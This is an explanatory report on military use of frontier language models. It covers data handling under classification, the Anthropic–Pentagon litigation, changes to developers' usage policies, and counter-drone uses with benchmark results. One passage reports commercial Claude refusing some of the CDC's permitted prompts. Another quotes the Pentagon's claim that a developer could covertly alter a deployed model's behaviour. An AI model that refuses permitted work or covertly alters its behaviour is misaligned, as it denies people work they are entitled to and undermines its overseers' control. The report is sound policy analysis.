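# Frontier language models in defence: uses, usage policies and the governance of training on military data

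## How a language model reaches a military network, and how military data reaches the model

Frontier language models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Developers train them on very large amounts of text, and often images. The models answer questions, summarise documents, write software and, when given access to other programs, carry out tasks with little supervision. Since 2024 the companies behind the best-known models, among them Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini), have loosened their restrictions on military use and supplied their models to armed forces. Their main military customer is the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the current administration also calls the Department of War. Its staff use the models to draft documents and sift intelligence. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on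 classified data* reports that they also use them to analyse targets in Iran.

Developers and governments now disagree over who sets the limits on a model's use once it runs on a military network, and over whether models may be trained on the data they process there. Both disputes depend on where the data goes and who holds the model.

### One intelligence report, followed through the system

In an invented half-page intelligence report, a source code-named HERON says that six missile launchers arrived on Tuesday at a warehouse in the port of Tarsk. The report contains two secrets, the launchers and the fact that someone with access to the warehouse talks to a foreign intelligence service.

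A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine what text it produces in response to a given text. During training, the developer's software gives the model a stretch of text, has it assign probabilities to the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word), and shifts the weights slightly to make the word that actually came next more likely. It repeats this over trillions of words. If the training text included the HERON report, each of the report's sentences would have shifted the weights a little. The model might then correctly complete a sentence about launchers in Tarsk for anyone who typed the beginning, even though nobody could find the report by inspecting the model. Models reproduce some passages of their training text word for word and lose most of the rest, and developers cannot reliably predict which passages a model will reproduce.

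Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an existing model, using a smaller and more specialised set of texts. The data company Scale AI made Defense Llama by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3, whose weights anyone can download. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* describes Defense Llama as an aid for planning military operations and analysing an adversary's vulnerabilities. If the HERON report had been in such a set, it would have affected the weights of the fine-tuned copy but not those of the original model. Its effect would probably have been stronger than in the initial training, because it would have been one document among thousands instead of billions.

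Inference means running the finished model. An analyst pastes the report into a chat window and asks for a two-line summary. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the next person who asks about Tarsk learns nothing from HERON. But the software around the model can log prompts and answers for audits, for fault-finding or to show users their past conversations. On an ordinary commercial service, the provider holds that log. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, warns that a provider could use uploaded documents for later training, or hold them in a cache that its own systems can access. A report used only for inference can therefore reach a later model's weights through the log.

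Retrieval gives the model access to an agency's documents without training it on them. Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the documents into passages, turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, and stores them in a vector database. When the analyst asks what moved into Tarsk this week, the software converts the question in the same way, finds the nearest passages, including HERON's, and adds them to the model's input along with the question. The model then answers by ordinary inference. The report stays in the database, and the model's weights don't change. As German describes, operators often set such systems to delete questions and answers when the session ends, which leaves no copy of the report outside the database.

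As far as is publicly known, classified material has reached language models only through inference and retrieval. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon is discussing whether to let companies train models on it as well.

### Classification levels and compartments

According to the broadcaster DW, the United States sorts sensitive information into three main levels: confidential, secret and top secret. Government computer networks follow the same divisions. The Pentagon rates cloud services on a scale of Impact Levels. Levels 4 and 5 cover unclassified information that needs controlled handling, and Level 6 systems hold data up to the secret level, according to the news report *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS*.

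A model approved for one military network is not automatically available on another. GenAI.mil, the chatbot platform that the Pentagon opened to its whole workforce in December 2025, handled only unclassified work when German described it in April 2026. More than a million people had signed on by then. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that OpenAI's product joined the tools approved for unclassified work in August 2026, after months of security testing. Models can be much less useful on government systems than on civilian ones. An official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents or connect the model to an inbox.

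Within a classification level, agencies divide information further into compartments, each open only to cleared people with a specific need to know. HERON's real name would be kept in one such compartment. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, now runs Unstructured, a company that prepares files for retrieval systems. He gave German the example of an analyst who works on Iraq and has no need to read reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology.

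Retrieval can respect that boundary if the agency has set the access rules correctly, because the software searches only the library that the analyst may open. A model's weights cannot, because they are the same for every user and carry no labels to show which document each fact came from. If an agency trains one model on all of its files, in Raymond's words, "Compartmentalization goes out the window." Agencies are still tempted to do so, because a model given only the few passages found by a search may miss a connection that runs across thousands of reports. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, described the choice to German as a catch-22 in which a model given plenty of data holds too much information and one given too little cannot do its job.

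### The suppliers between developer and user

Developers have mostly reached classified networks through other companies, which already had the accredited servers and knew the procurement rules. The arrangement for Claude is typical. In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced that US intelligence and defence agencies would get access to the Claude 3 and 3.5 models. Anthropic supplied the models, and AWS supplied the cloud, including SageMaker, its managed service for running them. Palantir, a data-analysis company that had long worked for the military, supplied its AI Platform, the software in which analysts and officials use the model and their data, and hosted it in its own environment accredited at Impact Level 6. The companies said the uses included reviewing documents, finding patterns in large amounts of data and helping officials decide in "time-sensitive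 situations while preserving their decision-making authorities." Because this was a sales announcement, it is poor evidence of how well any of it worked, though it reliably shows who supplied what.

Smaller firms supply supporting software. Unstructured cleans files for the library, Arize AI tests and monitors retrieval systems for errors, and Ask Sage sells a secure interface to several commercial models. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic made for national security customers. Their safeguards differ from those of Anthropic's civilian models, and they can analyse documents marked "Top Secret", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*.

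That order comes from one of two lawsuits that Anthropic brought after the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that allows the government to exclude a supplier's product on security grounds. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), found it undisputed that Anthropic's part in a Pentagon deployment ends with providing the model. On evidence that the government did not rebut, Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter a deployed model or shut it down. It also cannot send updates to a deployed model. It has to train a new model to replace the old one completely, and each time the cloud providers and the Pentagon run their own security tests and evaluations before approving the replacement. Any log of the HERON question would therefore be on the government's side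 of the chain, and the logging and access rules there would determine how much of it staff at the cloud provider or the integrator could read.

The government responds that a developer does not need remote control if it trains the model's next version. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted this argument in September 2026, when it voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's exclusion under a separate law. The court wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber," as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

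The developer does have power over the next version of the model, but this power is far slower and more open to scrutiny than a kill switch, because the customer can test that version and decline it. It is less clear how far the customer can rely on those tests. The District Court remarked that nothing in the administrative record explained why they would miss hidden biases. But Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the appeal hearing. She has a point, because evaluators see only how a model responds to the prompts they think to try.

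The customer can also replace the model, because it is only one part of the system. Until the dispute, Claude was one of the few language models approved for the Pentagon's classified networks. Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 7 companies to add AI to classified networks* (2026) reported that on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and AWS to put AI products on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Oracle joined them within hours, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). By September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, had told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, including everything that ran through Palantir. He called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake, whatever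 one thought of Anthropic, Vincent reports.

Such deals are hard to track from outside government. The Pentagon buys much of its AI through other transaction agreements, which are flexible contracts, often for prototypes, that fall outside ordinary federal procurement rules. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, explains that they are therefore exempt from disclosure on USAspending.gov, the government's public spending site. They did appear in another public database, but in late February 2026 its main website began redirecting visitors to a system that requires a login. The Pentagon's "frontier AI" awards to OpenAI and Anthropic were both other transaction agreements. According to Poulson, so was a $3.5 million OpenAI contract with the military's cyber command that almost nobody outside government had noticed.

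### Four places where a limit can sit

When a developer says it does not allow some military use, the limit may come from its usage policy, a contract, the model's safeguards or the law, each of which works differently.

A usage policy is the developer's published list of what customers may and may not do, and it binds only those who have agreed to it. For Pentagon work, the companies that offered Claude on their platforms agreed to a version with fewer restrictions than the civilian one. According to the District Court, this version permitted offensive cyber operations, certain kinds of intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

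The contract gives a usage policy its force, but it can also loosen or override the policy. An "any lawful use" term overrides it by letting the government use the model for every legal purpose, whatever the policy says. Somebody also has to know of a breach to enforce a contractual limit, and a developer that cannot see the prompts may never know. The court called the policy on Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

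Safeguards apply when a user sends the model a request. Some are tendencies to refuse that are trained into the model's weights, so they remain on any network where the model runs. Others are separate programs that monitor traffic and can block it. Claude Gov has only a weak version of this second kind, a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score but blocks nothing, and stores the scores where Anthropic cannot read them. The law also binds the people who use the model, regardless of what the software allows.

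Suppose an analyst asks Claude Gov to combine purchased location records with social media posts into a profile of every resident of an American city, and no statute forbids it. The legal assumption is plausible. Anthropic told the Pentagon during their negotiations that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address." The request would then be legal, but the usage policy would forbid it if the contract had adopted that policy. The monitor may record a high score but cannot block the request, so whether the model complies depends on its training. Under an "any lawful use" term, the usage policy would not forbid the request either.

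In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic did not want to stop that work, and when it learned of the refusals, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission.

A refusal trained into a model's weights stays there until someone retrains the model, even if the contract no longer requires it. The Pentagon's lawyers made a related argument in court, writing that whatever rights the contract gave the government, Anthropic could still "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to suit its own moral and policy judgments. The District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had done so or meant to.

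## Why developers dropped their bans on military work

Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all loosened rules that had kept their models out of some or all military work. Only OpenAI deleted a general ban on military use. Anthropic wrote exceptions into government contracts, Meta waived its ban for selected governments without changing its text, and Google withdrew a pledge on weapons and surveillance that had never excluded military customers.

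### What the policies allowed before and after

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm", with "weapons development" and "military and warfare" among its examples. Read literally, that ruled out even summarising an army's procurement forms. The new version told users not to harm themselves or others and kept weapons as an example but dropped the word "military", as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported two days later. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) records only that the January 2024 update made the rules clearer and added guidance for particular services.

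OpenAI's spokesman, Niko Felix, first told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember. He later added that it wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. OpenAI said in a statement in Verdict that the old ban on "military" uses had left it unclear whether such work was allowed. That is plausible, but an exception for cyber defence would have made this clear without removing the whole ban on military uses. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that the new wording left room to support military operations as long as the product was not itself a weapon. Eleven months later, OpenAI agreed to work on drone defence with the arms maker Anduril.

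OpenAI's current policy, in force since 20 November 2026, is stricter for ordinary customers. It bans the development, procurement and use of weapons, and it bars any national security, intelligence or law enforcement purpose "without our review and approval". But OpenAI can grant exceptions to particular partners. Its July 2026 principles for such partnerships do not exclude offensive military operations, and they describe targeting as "not categorically disallowed", though subject to heightened scrutiny. They rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of force without "appropriate human judgment". People can meet that condition without approving every action, for example by deciding in advance what type of target a system may engage, where and for how long. An approved military customer could therefore use OpenAI's models to help select targets, which is forbidden to everyone else.

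Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect in June of that year, did not ban military customers. It prohibited designing or producing weapons and tracking people without their consent, and listed "battlefield management applications" as an example of such tracking. It also let Anthropic agree different terms with certain governments if the company judged the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. The exceptions Anthropic announced in 2024 covered foreign intelligence analysis by selected agencies, for example to expose sabotage campaigns or warn of possible military activity. The bans on weapons design, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations stayed in place. When choosing agencies, Anthropic considers their legal powers, the independence of their oversight and their willingness to keep talking to the company, according to its *Exceptions to our Usage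 Policy*.

The Pentagon later received much wider permissions, including for the offensive cyber operations that the District Court described. Yet Anthropic's public *Usage Policy* became more detailed about weapons. Its November 2026 text forbids software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement" and the arming of drones, and it keeps the clause on government contracts. Readers cannot tell from the policy what Claude may do for an army, because that depends on the contract.

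Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3, which is still on its website, prohibits "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". But in November 2024 Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, opened Llama to US defence agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir. Clegg's examples in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) ranged from sorting aircraft maintenance documents to "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand got similar access, according to Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*.

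The following year Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* repeated the military ban. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that government agencies whose plans fall under the ban can ask for permission case by case. It also confirms that Meta cannot see what people type into a downloaded model or what they get back, so Meta would have to learn of an unauthorised military use in some other way. A separate policy covers the models Meta sells through its own online service, according to ConductAtlas's comparison of Meta's terms.

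Google made its pledge in 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. It let the contract lapse and promised not to develop weapons or certain surveillance systems, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). The pledge also covered other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", as quoted in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. It still allowed Google to sell email or translation software to an army.

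On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the list of excluded uses. The replacement calls for "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). In *Responsible AI*, the blog post that announced the new principles, Google promises to act consistently with international law and human rights, and to assess whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks". The post does not mention the deleted pledge, an omission the Office of Senator Markey raised in a letter to the company. The 2018 rule would have required Google to turn down guidance software for a missile whatever its benefits, but Google now weighs benefits against risks, and an outsider cannot predict the result.

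### The race with China

Clegg warned that China and other competitors were "investing heavily to leap ahead of the U.S." Google declared in the post announcing its new principles that "democracies should lead in AI development". OpenAI (2024) had used almost the same words the previous October. In its 2026 principles, OpenAI went further, warning that the balance of power could shift against democratic government if authoritarian states had advanced AI and the United States and its allies did not.

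That can be true without justifying any one company's change of policy. To justify it, military use of language models would have to bring a real advantage, and the United States would have to miss out on that advantage if the company stayed out. On the first condition, the companies' announcements list uses of their models but give no measured military results. The second looks doubtful, because the Pentagon replaced Claude in most of its classified work within months of excluding Anthropic. The argument is stronger against a refusal by the whole American industry, which would bind US developers and leave Chinese ones free.

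The argument has a further problem for Meta, because anyone can download Llama, including a laboratory that works for the Chinese military. The licence forbids this, but Meta could not detect it. Clegg mainly argued that some open model would become the world's standard "whether the United States engages or not", and that an American one would be better. This is a reason to publish good models, but using them to plan military operations needs a further argument.

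Some US alliances also complicate the appeal to democracy. OpenAI concedes that some important US partners "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework", and it counts strategic alignment in their favour but does not treat it as decisive. QOSHE's *Whose National Security?* (2025) contrasts the company's present position with its 2015 founding announcement, in which it aimed to benefit "humanity as a whole" and named no adversaries. OpenAI replies that its duty is still to all of humanity, which it says would be worse off if authoritarian states gained the advantage. Whether people find this persuasive will depend largely on their view of how the United States uses its military power.

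The Intercept sued for the contracts that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed with the Pentagon in July 2025. The contracts show that the companies agreed to provide risk forecasts and advise on AI strategy, and that Google also agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI. The companies therefore help the Pentagon assess the threats that justify buying their products. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that these forecasts "emphasize self-beneficial skewed risks such as a purported AI arms race".

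This is a conflict of interest even if the companies' forecasts about China's military plans are right, and it doesn't show that they are wrong. Khlaaf proposes independent assessment, which would also help the companies if their warnings are sound.

This reason supports more military work than any other the companies give. If the aim is to match a rival's strength, better weapons matter more than better maintenance manuals, so the argument justifies weapons as readily as analysis. The appeal to democracy limits the argument, because a government that used AI to watch its whole population would damage the democracy that the technological lead is supposed to protect. According to AI Spectrum India, Anthropic gives that reason for refusing mass domestic surveillance, while it supports lawful foreign intelligence work and partially autonomous defence systems.

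### Protecting soldiers and civilians

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the Anduril partnership by saying it would protect US military personnel, The Washington Times (2024) reported. The project was initially meant to detect and respond to hostile drones, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan*. Anthropic made a related argument for intelligence analysis, saying that early warning of an attack opens "a window for diplomacy to prevent or deter" it. OpenAI also proposed using its technology to study and reduce harm to civilians, and later added in its principles that AI may help people use force more precisely.

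These are claims about results, so somebody could test them. A drone detector protects a base if it finds more drones, or finds them sooner, without mistaking more friendly aircraft for hostile ones. A more accurate targeting tool, however, can still lead to more strikes on the wrong targets. Suppose a unit carries out 100 strikes and 10 of them hit the wrong target. If a new tool halves the error rate to 5% but saves so much time that the unit carries out 300 strikes, the unit hits 15 wrong targets.

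The companies' announcements contain no measurements of either kind. In 2024 Khlaaf predicted to The Intercept that biased and invented output would make operations less precise and kill civilians. Models have become much more accurate since then, so error rates from that time no longer prove her point. But the developers have not published error rates from the field that would rebut her, and they may not have any. The Intercept reports that when Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. His answer does not establish that Claude was involved, but it suggests that a developer can be unable to find out whether its product protects or endangers civilians.

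The protective argument is most convincing for drone defence, early warning and aircraft repair. It supports work on weapons only if the claim about precision holds, and that claim most needs evidence. It may be hard for a company to accept only the defensive work. Suchman argued in 2024 that a weapon is one part of a larger system that includes command and control, and that it would be "disingenuous" to help build warfighting platforms while denying any involvement with weapons. OpenAI now also rejects a fixed line between offence and defence, because the same capability can serve either. Suchman concluded that a ban limited to weapons could let a company avoid the question of military contracts, whereas OpenAI concludes that offensive uses should be considered case by case.

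### A careful supplier instead of a careless one

A developer can believe that military AI is dangerous and still supply it, because it thinks armies will use AI anyway and should buy it from someone careful. OpenAI made a similar argument in February 2026 when it announced its agreement for classified networks. It wrote that other laboratories had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" and relied mainly on usage policies, and that its own agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one, including Anthropic's.

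Good evidence supports the premise that armies will go ahead regardless. Project Maven continued with other contractors after Google left, and the Pentagon replaced Claude. But the ease of replacement also weakens the conclusion, because a customer that can change suppliers within months need not put up with one whose caution gets in the way. The argument works only if the careful supplier is very hard to replace or its rivals insist on the same limits.

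OpenAI described its three red lines, on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, as "generally shared by several other frontier labs", and it asked the Pentagon to offer the same agreement to all AI companies. In *How OpenAI caved to the Pentagon on AI surveillance*, Field disputes that OpenAI secured the limits that Anthropic had been excluded for demanding, and argues that Altman misstates the law. If Field is right, the Pentagon replaced a supplier that had firm limits with one that had weaker limits, the outcome that careful suppliers were supposed to prevent.

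The argument that one company's refusal would change nothing is also somewhat circular, because each company that starts military work makes the argument easier for the next to use. By February 2025 Google could point to rival language-model developers already working for the military, which it could not have done in 2018, and it mentioned in its blog post that many organisations and governments were developing AI for national security.

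This reasoning can also apply to weapons, since states will build them anyway, but only where the developer's care makes a practical difference, for instance because the model refuses to choose targets without supervision. If the contract permits every lawful use and the developer can neither see nor block requests, that care has very little effect on the battlefield.

### Influence from the inside

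In 2024 OpenAI wrote that it wanted to help set norms for the responsible use of AI in national security. In its principles of July 2026, the company is more modest about its authority. It acknowledges that nobody elected it and that it is not an oversight body, but proposes to explain to agencies, courts and lawmakers what its models can do, and to identify uses for which AI is not ready. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) also supports legislation on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

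The contracts that The Intercept obtained confirm that developers have access to decision-makers. Google was to lead seminars on responsible AI, and all four companies were to take part in simulated scenarios with the Pentagon. A February 2026 amendment allows OpenAI to send engineers to combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US military operations. But the contracts also call for feedback on how to deliver AI at scale "to meet the warfighter's needs", and such advice leads to more use rather than restraint. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the documents show engineers "working in lockstep" with the military and cast doubt on the contractual limits the companies describe.

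To demonstrate influence, a developer would have to show that it persuaded the Pentagon to abandon or postpone a planned use. The companies name no such case in their statements. Some cases may be secret, and the Pentagon doesn't listen to companies that stay outside. But in the best-known attempt, Anthropic, the first frontier developer on the classified networks, insisted on two limits and the government excluded it. Its refusal to drop them probably did more than its earlier cooperation to bring surveillance and autonomous weapons before the courts and the public.

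Even if a developer can influence the military by working with it, that justifies the relationship more than it justifies supplying any particular product. OpenAI could explain the weaknesses of language models to officials while supplying them only with translation or document analysis. To defend weapons work on this ground, a developer would have to show that the Pentagon listens only to companies that help build weapons.

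### The commercial motive

Critics argue more simply that the developers want a share of the Pentagon's budget of nearly a trillion dollars. The contracts of July 2025 were worth up to $200 million for each company. OpenAI had reported annualised revenue of about $10 billion the month before, and Anthropic reported more than $5 billion that August. If the Pentagon had paid the full sum within a year, it would have added about 2% to OpenAI's revenue and 4% to Anthropic's. Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in about $350 billion in 2024, so the same sum would have added less than 0.1% to its revenue.

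So the first contracts alone cannot explain the change, but the hope of larger ones might. A company that wants a share of future military spending has to obtain security approvals and learn the procurement rules now. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by early 2024, is also a major defence contractor and resells OpenAI's software. Meta has a commercial interest too, although it gives Llama away. The Information reported that Meta was recruiting a director to promote the use of its AI across federal, state and local government, and Fortune (2024) interpreted Clegg's announcement as an attempt to establish Meta's version of open-source AI as the correct one.

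Some also suspect political calculation. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that Google acted only weeks after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended Donald Trump's inauguration. The timing suggests a political motive for Google, but it cannot explain the other three developers' decisions, which they made in 2024, under President Biden.

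The pursuit of Pentagon revenue does not easily explain Anthropic's conduct in 2026, because the company gave up that business rather than drop two restrictions. It may still care about money, and a reputation for firmness may help it win civilian customers. The profit motive gives most reason to doubt claims that outsiders cannot check, such as how well a company's safeguards work on a classified network or how far the United States would fall behind without its models.

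## Drone detection: OpenAI with Anduril, and Ukraine's shared battlefield data

In December 2024, OpenAI agreed to supply Anduril with a model for drone defence, and the companies also planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's records of drone threats. In 2026, Ukraine began letting companies, and later an ally, train models on recordings from its war with Russia. How much a language model can add to either effort depends on what a counter-drone system already does without one and how much time there is to respond to a drone.

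### From the first echo to the response

Suppose a drone half a metre across flies towards a base at 40 metres a second, and the base's radar picks it up 2 kilometres away. The radar sends out radio pulses and detects their echoes. An echo's delay gives the object's distance, and the shift in the echo's frequency gives the object's speed. Radar works in the dark and covers a wide area, but a small plastic drone can return an echo as weak as a bird's.

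A radio receiver can pick up the signals between a drone and its pilot, but it cannot detect a drone that follows a stored route in radio silence. Even when a receiver detects a drone, it may not identify the type (Cranny-Evans, 2024), so defenders combine receivers with radar and cameras.

A camera shows what the object looks like and whether it is carrying anything, but only if it points in the right direction. At 2 kilometres, a camera with a 60-degree view covers about 2,300 metres of sky from side to side. If the picture is 1,920 pixels across, each pixel covers 1.2 metres and the drone is less than half a pixel wide. To make the drone even five pixels wide, the operator has to narrow the view to about 5.5 degrees. With a view that narrow, the camera will probably miss the drone unless the radar supplies the direction.

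The system now has several reports that may concern the same object. Fusion software keeps a track for each object, a running estimate of its position and speed. When a new report arrives, the software predicts where each object should be by then, matches the report to the nearest plausible track and corrects that track. It gives more weight to the radar for distance and to the camera for direction. A wrong match can make the software count one drone as two, or treat a drone and a nearby gull as one object.

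Anduril's Lattice software connects sensors, operators and weapons from different manufacturers. In September 2026, US Northern Command used it as the common platform for a counter-drone exercise in Arizona. *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise* (Vincent, 2026) reports that at least 20 vendors took part and had to feed their sensor data, radar tracks and targeting data into Lattice.

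Classification software then estimates whether a track is a drone, a bird or an aeroplane. Judging the threat is harder, because a hobbyist, a smuggler and an attacker can all fly the same model of drone. The judgement depends on the drone's heading, its payload, the day's flight permissions and recent incidents nearby. Someone then decides whether to act, within the law and the unit's rules of engagement. The unit may jam the drone's control link or destroy the drone. At the Arizona exercise, the vendors tried interceptor drones and shotgun-based weapons.

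### Fifty seconds

At 40 metres a second, the drone covers the 2 kilometres in 50 seconds, and every delay reduces the time left to respond. A language model can add a substantial delay. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) reports a median of 5.7 seconds for one answer from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in a simulated perimeter defence. The other delays in this table are invented but plausible.

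| Step | Delay (seconds) | Time left (seconds) | Distance of the drone (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The radar confirms the track over several sweeps | 3 | 47 | 1,880 |
| The camera turns and software classifies the object | 5 | 42 | 1,680 |
| A language model assesses the track | 5.7 | 36.3 | 1,452 |
| The operator reads the assessment and decides | 15 | 21.3 | 852 |
| An interceptor takes off and reaches the drone | 15 | 6.3 | 252 |

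With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper Google model that took a median of 2.0 seconds in the same simulation, the interceptor would meet the drone 400 metres from the base. If the operator asked the slower model a second question and waited for the answer, the distance would shrink to 24 metres. These distances assume median response times, and half of the answers took longer.

The delay matters only if somebody is waiting for the answer, and a model can write its assessment while the camera is still turning. Its summary can also save the operator time. Reading and deciding take 15 seconds in this example, and a summary that cut this to 10 would almost make up for the time the model took to write it.

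### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the base's sensors produce 1,000 tracks a day, 2 of which are hostile drones. A detector that catches 99% of the hostile drones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless tracks will raise an average of 1.98 correct alerts and 9.98 false ones a day. Only about one in six alerts is real, even though the detector is very accurate, because harmless tracks outnumber hostile ones by 499 to 1.

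A second check by a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, would help. Suppose the model looks at the picture behind each alert, confirms 90% of the real drones and wrongly confirms 10% of the false alarms. If its errors are independent of the detector's, 1.78 real alerts and 1.00 false alerts remain each day, so nearly two in three are real.

But the second check also makes the system miss more attacks. The detector alone misses one hostile drone every 50 days, while the two together miss one every four or five days. The two models' errors are also unlikely to be fully independent, since a blurred picture can mislead both. For a base that can tolerate false alarms but not a hit, it is safer to have the language model rank and comment on the alerts than to let it delete any.

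### What tests of language models have found

Small specialised models remain better than frontier language models at detecting and tracking drones. They process radar signals or video frames directly, many times a second, and need to recognise only a few kinds of object. A frontier language model is slower because it has to convert the same data into a long sequence of text and image fragments and then generate its answer piece by piece. However, it can also describe objects that fit no predefined category.

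*DroneGround* (Pandat, Rajasekhar and colleagues, 2026) combines a small detector with PaliGemma, a small vision-language model from Google. The detector, trained on drones and birds, finds the drone and cuts it out of the picture. PaliGemma then describes what the drone is carrying. Because real pictures of drones with payloads are scarce, the researchers rendered about 100,000 images with a video-game engine. They fine-tuned PaliGemma on roughly 5,500 captioned pictures, of which only about 250 showed real drones.

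On 3,500 test images, some synthetic and some real, this combination achieved an F1 score of 96.3%. The F1 score combines the share of reported payloads that are correct with the share of all payloads present that the system detects. A conventional detector with a fixed list of payload types scored 82.5%, mainly because it missed more than a quarter of the payloads. Isolating the drone first helped, since the fine-tuned PaliGemma scored 92.8% on whole images.

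The researchers also kept guns out of the training pictures, then tested both systems on drones carrying them. PaliGemma scored 80.4% and the fixed-list detector 42.7%. PaliGemma often reported only that the drone was carrying something, without recognising a gun, but that would still be useful to an operator. Processing took 22 milliseconds a picture, during which the drone in the example flies less than a metre. The system failed mostly on payloads that were tiny, blurred or hidden behind the drone's body, which are common problems at long range. The scores may also be lower at an actual base, because the training data included so few real drones and the test was partly synthetic.

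General models have had trouble with small objects in aerial pictures. *MM-UAVBench* (2025) tests perception, reasoning and planning with questions about images taken by low-flying drones. On this benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 54.6% of questions correctly, against 80.4% for people and about 25% for guessing. It read text in street scenes better than people did, but scored 24% and 25% on two counting tasks where guessing would give 20%. People also did poorly on those tasks, scoring 42% and 29%.

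Google has since released stronger models, so the overall gap is probably smaller now, but newer work still examines the difficulty with small targets. *Drone-PUR* (Wu, Cao et al., 2026) tested models on 11 tasks with 20,000 human-reviewed samples and found that those with better perception also reasoned better about the scenes. This makes sense, because a model cannot reason correctly about a drone it has not detected. However, both benchmarks use views from drones, while a base's cameras mostly view drones from below.

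Delay causes more trouble when the target is moving. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes *DroneCATS*, a benchmark in which ten models each steered a drone towards a named target, such as a white car. At each step, the model received a camera image and chose whether to fly to a point, turn, think or declare that it had arrived. Each model made 160 simulated flights, and the researchers repeated some of the tests with real drones.

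Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 87.5% of the flights towards a visible, stationary target but in only 55% when the target moved. GPT-5, an older model, did worse than Gemini on stationary targets (55%) but better on moving ones (62.5%). Park and colleagues attribute the difference to speed, since Gemini took 3.5 seconds a step and GPT-5 took 1.4. A drone flying at 40 metres a second covers 140 metres in 3.5 seconds, so no interceptor could rely on steering that slow.

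The researchers then fine-tuned a model with only 2 billion weights, which took 0.6 seconds a step. Fine-tuning raised its success rate in simulation from 0% to 31%. That was still well below the best frontier models, but the small model beat them on a real drone. For interception, a small model with suitable training data may therefore be more useful than a large one with better general knowledge.

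Ullah and colleagues tested models' decisions in a simulation where four defenders had to stop intruders from reaching a protected area within 40 seconds. In some runs a bird and two civilian drones also flew towards the area, and the models received a picture of every object. GPT-6.1 Sol never lost a defender to a harmless object in the ten runs where it was in charge. The teams that used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost 12 defenders in 15 runs, 11 of them to civilian drones. Both models did much worse when the intruders looked like something harmless.

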